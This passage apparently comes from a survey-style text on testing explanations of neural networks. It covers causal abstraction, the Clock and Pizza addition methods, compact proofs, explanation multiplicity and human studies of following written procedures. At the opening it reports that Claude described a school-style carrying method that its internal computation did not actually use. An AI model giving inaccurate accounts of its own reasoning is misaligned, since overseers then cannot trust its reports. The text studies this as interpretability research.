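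When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method people learn at school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that help.

The school method also gives 95, so comparing Claude's description with its answers would not have revealed the problem. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) criticises many tests of models' explanations for looking only at text and outputs.

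Researchers can learn more by intervening on the network, though one intervention may not settle which algorithm it runs. In a related experiment, Claude was about to complete the year in a journal reference as 1995, using the same "6 + 9" signal for the last digit. The researchers replaced this signal with the one for "9 + 9", and the year became 1998. This confirms that the model uses the signal, but it doesn't rule out carrying, which would give the same last digit. The evidence against carrying is the other route, which estimates the whole sum and has no counterpart in the school method. Anthropic also warns that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so Claude's method may involve more than these two routes.

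### Two ways to add on a clock

The network that Nanda and colleagues explained adds numbers by adding angles on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar small transformers on the same kind of sum, addition modulo 59, and found that some of them use a different method.

Zhong and colleagues call the known method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but then finds the point halfway between the two numbers' positions and checks which line through the centre that point lies on.

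A 12-hour clock shows why this works. From the centre, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the point halfway between 10 and 6 lies towards 8. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both points are on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every other pair that adds up to 4 has its halfway point on that line. Each possible answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer from the line without adding any angles.

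The Pizza can't add two numbers directly opposite each other. The centre of the clock is halfway between 1 and 7, and also halfway between 2 and 8. All the lines cross there, so the point doesn't show whether the answer is 8 or 10. With 59 evenly spaced numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

This weakness lets us tell the methods apart. Under the Clock, the right answer should get the same score whichever two numbers the network adds. Under the Pizza, that score shrinks as the point halfway between the two numbers gets closer to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, it is 0.97 of the maximum for neighbouring numbers and 0.26 for numbers five hours apart.

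Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention always treated both numbers equally. The standard transformer's score depended little on how far apart the numbers were, as expected if it used the Clock, while the other's depended on this strongly. The Clock needs to multiply one quantity by another, which attention can do, so it makes sense that a network without normal attention would learn something else. As they varied the strength of the attention and the width of the network, the method that networks learned changed abruptly between the Clock and the Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and others used neither method.

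When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, although it was the wrong algorithm. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have accepted that fit and attributed the remaining variation to noise.

Whether the two methods count as different also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In both kinds of network, each group of units responds to numbers at roughly even intervals. A unit that responds strongly to 20, for example, might also respond to 16 and 24. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups pick out one number. That description is true of both networks,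 but a reader can't tell from it which pairs of numbers are hard for the Pizza.

### Changing a number in the middle of a sum

Interventions on a network can directly test whether it follows an algorithm's steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the sum at a particular location, and then adds the third.

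1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activity at the location. If the hypothesis is right, this activity stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but overwrite the location with the recorded activity.
4. The network should now add 9 and 3, so the output should be 12.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each quantity in the algorithm corresponds to its own set of units in the network, and changing any quantity in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The network may contain many more connections than the algorithm, as long as they don't disturb this match.

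Getting 12 in this example is weaker evidence than it seems. If the location holds the sum of the second and third numbers, the network adds 1 to 5 + 6 and also gets 12. If it holds the sum of the first and third, the network adds 2 to 4 + 6, which is 12 again. A different second input separates the three hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 6, 9 |
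|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 13 |
| Second + third | 12 | 16 |
| First + third | 12 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

So researchers have to choose interventions as carefully as they choose inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats all three partial sums as rival hypotheses about GPT-2 small, an early language model that the paper's researchers trained on this task.

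The last row of the table shows the advantage of a swap over *probing*, an older method. A probe is a small program that learns to read a quantity, such as the sum of the first two numbers, from a network's activity. It may succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. In that case a swap leaves the output at 6, which shows that the network doesn't use the quantity.

Few algorithms predict the result of every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the abstraction exact when the algorithm predicts every result, and approximate otherwise. The more results it predicts, the closer the approximation. Geiger and colleagues found an approximate match between a step-by-step procedure from logic and the internal activity of a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. This model was right on 88% of a difficult set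 of problems. An older type of network was right on only 46%, and its internal activity showed no such match.

### Replacing part of the network with code

Whereas a swap changes one quantity on one run, replacement substitutes the stated code for a whole component on every input. Filan's standard for pseudocode requires this for the entire network. If the code is missing something important, the network's performance falls, and the size of the drop measures how much the explanation leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some published explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers patch them in.

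Replacing a component with code tests the code's outputs but not the steps that produce them. If the component adds by the Pizza method and the code adds by the Clock method, the rest of the network may work just as well with the code. The test is therefore most informative when the components are small, or when researchers have also tested the steps inside each one by intervention.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

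A proof can cover every input, including those nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The interpretation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and outputs what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 40, or about 53% of the total.

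To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues assume the worst about everything the interpretation doesn't explain. They also use the network's structure to avoid checking most lists. For example, the network is certain to get the list 7, 20, 41, 12 right if it gets the right answer on simpler lists that keep 41 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and use at most one of 7 and 20. The same simpler lists cover many longer combinations. Gross and colleagues reduce the work further by treating the attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, which is nearly true.

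| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.92% | About 141 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use the rest of the interpretation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they rely more on the interpretation, which is only approximately true. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely. This suggests grading an interpretation by whether a short proof based on it gives a high guarantee, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this for any explanation of how a network works. A high guarantee alone is no evidence for an interpretation, since trying every list gives the highest guarantee without using any interpretation.

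The method has trouble with small errors that pass through several stages. They may mostly cancel out in practice, but unless researchers can explain why, the proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. These networks have a single layer, and the problem would probably be worse in deeper ones. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for estimates of what typically happens, which is the approach of ARC, the group that funded their research.

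### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may pass the same tests perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. There are several ways to build this function from simpler logical steps, including "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*".

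The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that computed the right answers without the rest of the network. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also took two particular algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

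No network had exactly one sub-network explanation, and the problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can choose between explanations in the same way. The choice matters more to an engineer repairing the network, because two explanations may place the same step in different units, and the engineer has to decide which units to change.

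Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since many can be equally simple. It would also be odd to reject a completely different explanation only because it uses one more unit.

A more promising reply is that the example is too small, although the problem also appeared in a larger network. "Exclusive or" has only four possible combinations of inputs, so little can separate one explanation from another. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number did not clearly keep falling beyond four functions. The larger network was trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and the researchers found 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

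Later work has taken the question beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternative circuits in three families of language models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, all within the range that experts would defend. Different choices lead to different circuits, which don't all do the same thing, so they are not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

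### What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Some of these disputes depend on what "run" means. On the simplest definition, a system runs an algorithm if its successive states can be paired with the algorithm's steps. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this definition is far too permissive, because the states a rock passes through in an afternoon could be paired with the steps of quicksort, and the rock would then count as sorting a list.

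Interventions show that a rock isn't running an algorithm, even if someone labels its states as the algorithm's steps, because nobody can change the state labelled "pivot" and get a different result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore define running an algorithm in terms of causal abstraction. They add that researchers may first have to translate the network's activity into other quantities.

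One example is a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find a set of units that held the result for one pair, but they found that result after a rotation, which replaces the activity of single units with weighted sums of the activity of several units.

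A rotation is a simple translation, but the test becomes worthless if the translation is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The paper also demonstrates this with language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Yet under some translations, the correct algorithm predicted the result of every swap.

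Geiger and colleagues accept that their definition depends on which translations one allows, and think the choice should be guided by how well the resulting explanations predict and generalise. Sutter and colleagues' experiments also suggest repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network, with equally flexible translations. If the copy passes too, the result is weak evidence about what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training went on, so researchers can also learn something from how complex the translation needs to be.

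Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, objects that searching a network for parts that match an algorithm's steps has explained only a few tasks in a few networks. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that neural networks don't run algorithms at all. Morrison proposes instead that the algorithm a network runs depends on how quickly the network learns related tasks.

Suppose a network has learned to turn 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 6, 8, 10. It might be calculating 2*x* + 2 or 2(*x* + 1). Now train it further on one of two new tasks:

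- The outputs 6, 10, 14, 18 are 4*x* + 2. Getting there from 2*x* + 2 takes one change, from 2 to 4. From 2(*x* + 1) it takes two, because the new formula is 4(*x* + ½).
- The outputs 8, 12, 16, 20 are 4(*x* + 1). Getting there from 2(*x* + 1) takes one change. From 2*x* + 2 it takes two, because the new formula is 4*x* + 4.

A network that learns the first task faster is therefore more likely to be calculating 2*x* + 2, and one that learns the second faster is more likely to be calculating 2(*x* + 1). A network that has memorised the four answers has to change each of them separately, so it should learn both tasks equally fast. Morrison trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights, and one learned the first task faster while the other learned the second faster.

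This test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers, without anyone first finding the relevant parts of the network. But it implies that the algorithm a network runs depends partly on the method used to train it further, so two identical copies could run different algorithms because their owners would retrain them differently. Morrison accepts this strange consequence and considers it less objectionable than it looks. The test also compares only the candidates someone has thought of, and it doesn't predict which inputs the network will get wrong.

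### Testing the tests

Researchers have also tested the scores they use to judge explanations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty of these scores to see which can distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. It uses ten simulated systems with explanations that experts agree on, along with versions in which the explanation is wrong.

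Only scores based on interventions did so reliably, and only if they also tested the parts that an explanation leaves out. In the three-number sum, that means changing units that supposedly play no role and checking that the answer stays the same. Méloux and colleagues propose a score that does this and also compares the intermediate quantities, whereas the usual swap test compares only the final output. Their score passed on all ten systems, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions. Real networks are harder because nobody knows the right explanation in advance.

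To test a circuit in a language model, researchers usually keep the circuit and replace the signals from everything else with signals from another prompt, with averages or with zeros. The choice of replacement strongly affects the result. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. For circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit that scored better on a standard measure reproduced the model's answers less well in 13% to 24% of pairs.

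In one task, the model completes a year so that it is later than a given year. Geng and colleagues edited a published circuit for this task to make alternatives. The worse circuit scored higher in 4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53% when they were zeros. These higher-scoring but worse circuits were about 26 percentage points less accurate than the ones they were compared with. Geng and colleagues think part of the reason is that the circuit receives signals that would never occur in the intact model, so the score partly reflects how well a circuit works under unusual conditions. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the better circuit then scored higher in 96.

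Different scores can also rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this to three choices behind every score: which cases to compare, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the results. A report that an explanation is 95% faithful should therefore state all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, proposes judging explanations on five dimensions. Four concern the network, including how much of its behaviour the explanation covers and whether the result holds up when researchers train the network again. The fifth is whether people can understand and use the explanation, which experiments on the network can't measure.

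## Testing whether people can run the procedure

To test whether people can use a written procedure, researchers have to give it to people who have never seen it and check their answers, but few do. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, complain that papers typically call a model interpretable without measuring how well anyone performs with it.

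Donald Michie had asked for such a measurement in 1988. He sorted learning programs into three grades:

- *Weak.* The program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- *Strong.* The program also writes out what it has learned in symbols.
- *Ultra-strong.* The program also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than people who studied the same data without its help.

Most machine learning is weak in this sense. Programs that produce scoring systems are strong, because anyone can read the points. Showing that such a program is also ultra-strong requires an experiment on people. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reported in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that they knew of no earlier attempt at one.

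### One group gets the text, the other gets examples

Suppose the clinic now has a rule for deciding which patients a doctor should see first. A test of the rule needs these decisions:

- *People.* Recruit people like those who will use the rule, so volunteers and not doctors, and divide them into two groups at random. Give everyone a short test beforehand, in case they can already do the task.
- *Study.* One group studies the text for half an hour. The other spends the same time on records of past patients with the right answers.
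- *The page.* Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program as people's mean accuracy after "brief study" and without seeing the text again. The clinic's volunteers would keep the page, so they should have it in the test.
- *New cases.* Use patients that neither group has studied. Otherwise people can succeed by remembering answers.
- *Measurements.* Record the answer and the time for every case.

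Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect as the mean score with the explanation minus the mean score without it. Here are invented scores for five volunteers in each group, who judged 20 patients with one complaint and 20 with several:

| | With the text | Examples only | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint | 19, 20, 18, 12, 16 (mean 17) | 11, 14, 10, 13, 12 (mean 12) | +5 |
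| Several complaints | 9, 8, 10, 7, 6 (mean 8) | 10, 9, 11, 10, 10 (mean 10) | −2 |

The text helps with simple patients and does harm with complicated ones. The average effect over all the patients is +1.5, so reporting only the average would hide the harm. With so few people, chance could also explain much of the difference. Researchers therefore report a *p* value, which is how often a difference at least this large would occur if the text had no effect. They usually want it below 0.05.

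A positive effect doesn't make the rule a white-box algorithm. Even with the simple patients, the volunteers who had the text were wrong 15% of the time, and the clinic accepts at most 2%. A rule that everybody can run can also have an effect of zero, if everybody works it out from the examples.

A study needs fewer predictors if it tests each one twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one. If the predictors are people, some may improve just because they get a second look.

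Acquaviva and colleagues tested whether one person could solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus by following instructions another person had written in ordinary language. In each puzzle, a few examples show how to turn one grid of coloured squares into another. The test is close to what the definition of a white-box algorithm requires.

### A thousand people work through small models

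Slack and colleagues imagined a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a computer. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and to argue about how the score would change if one fact were different. They turned these into two tasks and recruited 1,000 people online.

Each person got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all trained on made-up data. The tree was a diagram. For the other two models, the page broke the arithmetic into single steps with blanks to fill in, so nobody needed more than multiplication, addition and a search engine for the last formula. People first worked out whether the model's answer was yes or no. Then they saw the same inputs with one number slightly changed and had to give the new answer, without fresh blanks to fill in. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had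 really tried:

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time on each task. If everyone either did the original calculation correctly or guessed, about 54% ran the tree and only 20% ran the network. These rates are poor for such small models with every step shown on the screen. A network this small might well meet the clinic's limit on length, but it would fail the limit on errors. The setting may partly explain the low rates, since people earned $3.50 for a task that the researchers expected to take 20 to 30 minutes.

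Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needed, including look-ups and comparisons. The count can differ a lot between inputs to the same model. In one of their trees, an input that goes down five levels takes 17 operations, and one that goes down ten takes 32. People took longer when there were more operations, sometimes over half an hour for a network. They also made more mistakes on trees that needed more operations, but accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models.

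People consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. The experiment included no tree or regression of that length, so it can't show whether the length or the kind of model caused the failures.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used only one kind of model, a set of rules in which the reader looks for the one that applies. They varied how many lines the rules had, how many intermediate concepts the rules introduced, and how often terms appeared again. People had to work out the output, check whether a given output was right, or say how a change to the input would affect it.

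Slack and colleagues summarise six of these experiments, each with 150 people. People took longer with more complicated rules, but the researchers found no significant connection between complexity and accuracy. People seem to have stayed accurate by taking more time. If they had been short of time, they would probably have made more mistakes, as volunteers in a busy clinic might. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss a real difference between two texts.

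### Three texts that give the same answers

Two procedures can have the same outputs and still differ in how easily people learn them. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, compared three ways of writing down one rule, which soldiers at a checkpoint can use to judge approaching vehicles. The shortest version has three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian.
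2. If not, does it fail to slow down? If so, treat it as hostile.
3. If it does slow down, is there another sign of a threat, such as an intelligence warning? If so, treat it as hostile. Otherwise, treat it as civilian.

The second version was a full tree, which always asks all three questions and so has eight endings. The third was a table that lists the percentage risk for each of the eight combinations of answers. The reader treats anything above 50% as hostile.

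The researchers gave each version to 62 people, almost none of whom had military experience. After studying it for three minutes, people judged vehicles in realistic videos, with 17 to 28 seconds before each vehicle arrived. They got feedback each time and continued until they had judged every combination correctly five times in a row, which takes at least 40 videos. About 15 minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce the rule from memory.

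| | Three questions | Full tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of videos needed | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Mean share of wrong answers | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Reproduced the rule perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The differences in learning speed and errors are small, but the difference in memory is large. The full tree and the table both have eight cases to remember, and people made about as many mistakes with each. Far more people could reproduce the tree, though, so memory depends on layout as well as the number of cases. Tables did best in a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, as described by Muggleton and colleagues. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats tested.

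The checkpoint experiment can't measure the explanatory effect because nobody in it learned from examples alone. Participants watched at least 40 videos, so people who had never seen any version of the rule might have worked it out from the feedback.

Experiments like this are expensive, and they show which text is harder without showing why. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, therefore propose calculating a "cognitive complexity score" from the procedure itself. They first draw the procedure as a flow chart that contains only sequences of steps, choices, and repetitions. Any algorithm can be drawn this way. The score depends on how many elements there are, how many a person has to consider together, and what the person already knows.

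One of their examples is a shop's total revenue, found by multiplying each item's price by the quantity sold and adding up the results. Counting only items over $10 adds a choice, so it should be harder. The total revenue calculation is a single familiar element for someone who has learned the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the products, as one operation, but several elements for other people.

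A calculated score still has to match what people can do. Blum and Vempala's preparation cost, also calculated from the material, wrongly makes Morse code look easier to memorise than the Gettysburg Address.

### A rule that people could use but not find

In the 2018 experiment that first met Michie's ultra-strong standard, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the facts of a family tree as results from an invented branch of chemistry. The hidden rule was the familiar one for grandparents, which links *X* to *Y* if *X* is a parent of someone who is a parent of *Y*.

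Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules that fit examples, found the rule from a few positive and negative examples. People who saw only the examples could not work out the rule, but those who saw Metagol's rule could apply it correctly to new cases.

The rule was easy to use once stated, but the disguise made it hard to find. This case favours the machine, though, because the rule is very short and the people tested had no familiar names to help them.

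### Rules that made people worse at a game

Longer rules can do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first tried to teach noughts and crosses in three trials and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the amount of information overwhelmed the schoolchildren. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

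The learning program MIPlain produced rules for winning. A "pair" is two of the three territories a player needs to win, with the third still free.

- *To win in one move,* complete an island or a set of three resources.
- *To win in two moves,* move so that you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none. This is the fork from Newell and Simon's list.
- *To win in three moves,* move so that you have exactly one pair, and so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two moves.

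The main comparison included 58 people, recruited online and chosen because their scores on a first test were neither very high nor very low. They all looked for the best move in 15 positions, practised on nine, and then tried 15 more. During practice, everyone learned which moves were right. Half also got an explanation in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, of why one move won and another didn't.

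The explanations made no difference for one-move wins. For two-move wins, people who received explanations did better than those who did not (*p* = 0.028). For three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the score of the group given explanations fell (*p* = 0.005), and that group did worse than people who had learned without any explanation.

To account for this, Ai and colleagues proposed a *cognitive window* with two bounds. It builds on Michie's human window, which has limits on storage and calculation.

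The *learning bound* limits how complicated a rule can be before studying it does harm. The researchers picture a learner as searching through all the sets of rules that could be written with the available conditions. If a set has *n* rules, the number of possible sets is

*m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Here *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* the number of basic conditions, and *j* the largest number of conditions in one rule. The Island Game has *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so the formula gives 32ⁿ possibilities for *n* rules. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full, giving about 34 billion. Based on people's descriptions of their own strategies, the researchers put the limit at two rules for people recruited online and four for a group of university students. A strategy over the limit should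 have a negative effect, because people learn only part of it.

The *running bound* concerns the work of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues measure this work by adding up all the symbols a person has to keep track of while applying the rule. For finding a single legal move on a board of nine squares, the total is 34. A rule can help only if it takes less work than solving the problem with the minimum knowledge, which in this game is the legal moves and what counts as a win. The one-move rule is that minimum, so it can't help. The two-move rule saves work because a player can count pairs instead of thinking through every reply.

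Both bounds fit the results, but the researchers estimated the learning bound from the same experiment it is supposed to explain. A fair test would fix the number of rules in advance and try it on new people. The student group is too small to provide that test, since only nine students were in the comparison and only two of them had learned without explanations. The benefit is also less certain than the harm. A common correction for three comparisons lowers the *p* value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harm meets this threshold.

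Still, the harm is a reason to be careful about giving people a procedure slightly too long for them. Nobody asked to describe their three-move strategy could do so properly. They might have played better with the rules still in front of them.

### Learning to merge before learning to sort

If people can learn only a few rules at once, it may help to teach a long procedure in pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merging and sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. To merge two ordered rows, a person compares the first remaining item in each, takes the smaller one, and repeats. To merge 4, 6 with 2, 5, the person takes the 2, then the 4, then the 5, and finally the 6. A person can sort any list by repeatedly merging short ordered rows into longer ones, a method called merge sort.

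The participants worked with pictures of fruit whose weights they could compare only on a balance. About half learned merging before sorting, and the others learned them in the opposite order. In each half, some people also got explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. Nobody got an explanation of sorting. The analysis covers the 79 of the 124 recruits who had middling scores on a short reasoning test. Their answers earned 1 for a perfect order and less for an imperfect one. For example, 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 earned 0.66.

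People who learned merging first were better at sorting (*p* = 0.001). The explanations made no significant difference to either task. The running bound predicts this lack of effect for merging, because the explained method takes at least as much work as the obvious one.

Learning merging first may have helped people on the sorting test simply because they had practised sorting more recently. Everyone took that test last, and the people who learned sorting first had done the merging lesson in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to remember recent lessons better.

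The researchers also recorded which fruits people compared, and matched the comparisons with 24 sorting programs. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and had explanations, 7 did something like quicksort at least once in training and 13 did so in the test, though nobody had taught it to them. But there were four sorting problems in training and eight in the test, so people had twice as many chances to use it at least once. As a share of all their answers, quicksort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. Matching comparisons also don't show that a person could have stated the method.

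### Explanations that AI judges preferred

In the Island Game and sorting trials, experts had to design templates that turned the learned rules into English, and a new topic would need new templates. Ai, Langer and colleagues used language models for this work in their trial, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025, revised 2026).

People had to choose the best first test for finding the one faulty part in an electrical circuit. A good test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. If there are eight, a test that splits them into four and four gives one bit of information, whatever the result, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives 0.54 bits on average. A person's score was the average information their test would give, divided by that of the best available test.

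A learning program first found a strategy and wrote it as code. Two language models described the code in English, and a third turned their descriptions into an explanation. Three models then graded these explanations higher than ones a model had written directly from anonymised code. For the Island Game and for sorting, they also graded explanations made this way higher than the hand-made templates from those trials, even though the Island Game templates had helped people with two-move wins.

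The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations themselves before using any. For one of the three lessons, they found that several explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

The trial compared three groups, 144 people in all, who practised with visual feedback. Forty had only the feedback, 62 also had the model-written explanations, and 42 also had short explanations written by experts. Everyone then worked on 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The same strategy works well on all of them. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

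Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this group, people given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than people given either alternative, while the model-written explanations were no better than feedback alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the result could be due to chance, since there were several ways to divide the 144 people. If the effect is real, a plausible cause is that the experts' texts were brief and concentrated on how to choose a test, while the models' texts were longer, and the instructions for the AI judges rewarded depth and detail.

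The language models in this trial date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might write better explanations. Researchers would have to test those explanations on people to show this, because high grades from the AI judges did not predict better learning. People's ratings of explanations are not a reliable substitute either. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses from people who had to predict a model's output, sometimes after its input had been changed. Their ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them with the changed inputs.

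### Following the steps without knowing the purpose

Someone can pass all these tests without knowing what the procedure is for. Muggleton and colleagues tested for this knowledge in another experiment from 2018, with 78 students who had some training in logic programming. The students read short programs for four family relationships. Each program called its relationship "p", and some students also saw meaningless labels in place of the words "father" and "mother". The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether "p" held between two particular people, and had to suggest a meaningful name for the relationship.

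| Relationship | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Most students misnamed the grandfather program, but these students still answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly. They could follow the rules fairly well without knowing exactly what the rules described. Many of the wrong names for the grandparent program were merely too specific, such as "grandfather", so the students who gave them partly understood the program.

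Students who knew what they were calculating made fewer mistakes, especially with the ancestor program. The program is short but refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Recognising the relationship may have let students answer from common sense instead of working through the rules. In a pilot study, some students had written down names for the relationships before answering, without being told to. The more able students may also have been better at both tasks.

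Shortening the text did little to raise students' scores. The great-grandparent program needs eight rules without a separate definition of "parent" and three with one. The shorter version raised scores only among students who saw meaningless labels and answered the questions before naming the relationship, and the evidence for that increase was weak (*p* = 0.09).

A white-box algorithm doesn't have to come with an explanation of its purpose, but researchers can still ask people what the procedure is for, or give them a copy with a mistake in it and see whether they notice. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) suggests asking whether an explanation helps people see when a system is about to go wrong.

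Suppose a man has just collapsed in the clinic's waiting room, and the rule gives him no points. A volunteer who knows only the steps would add up his points correctly and leave him to wait, while one who also knows that the rule is meant to find urgent patients might notice that it has missed him.
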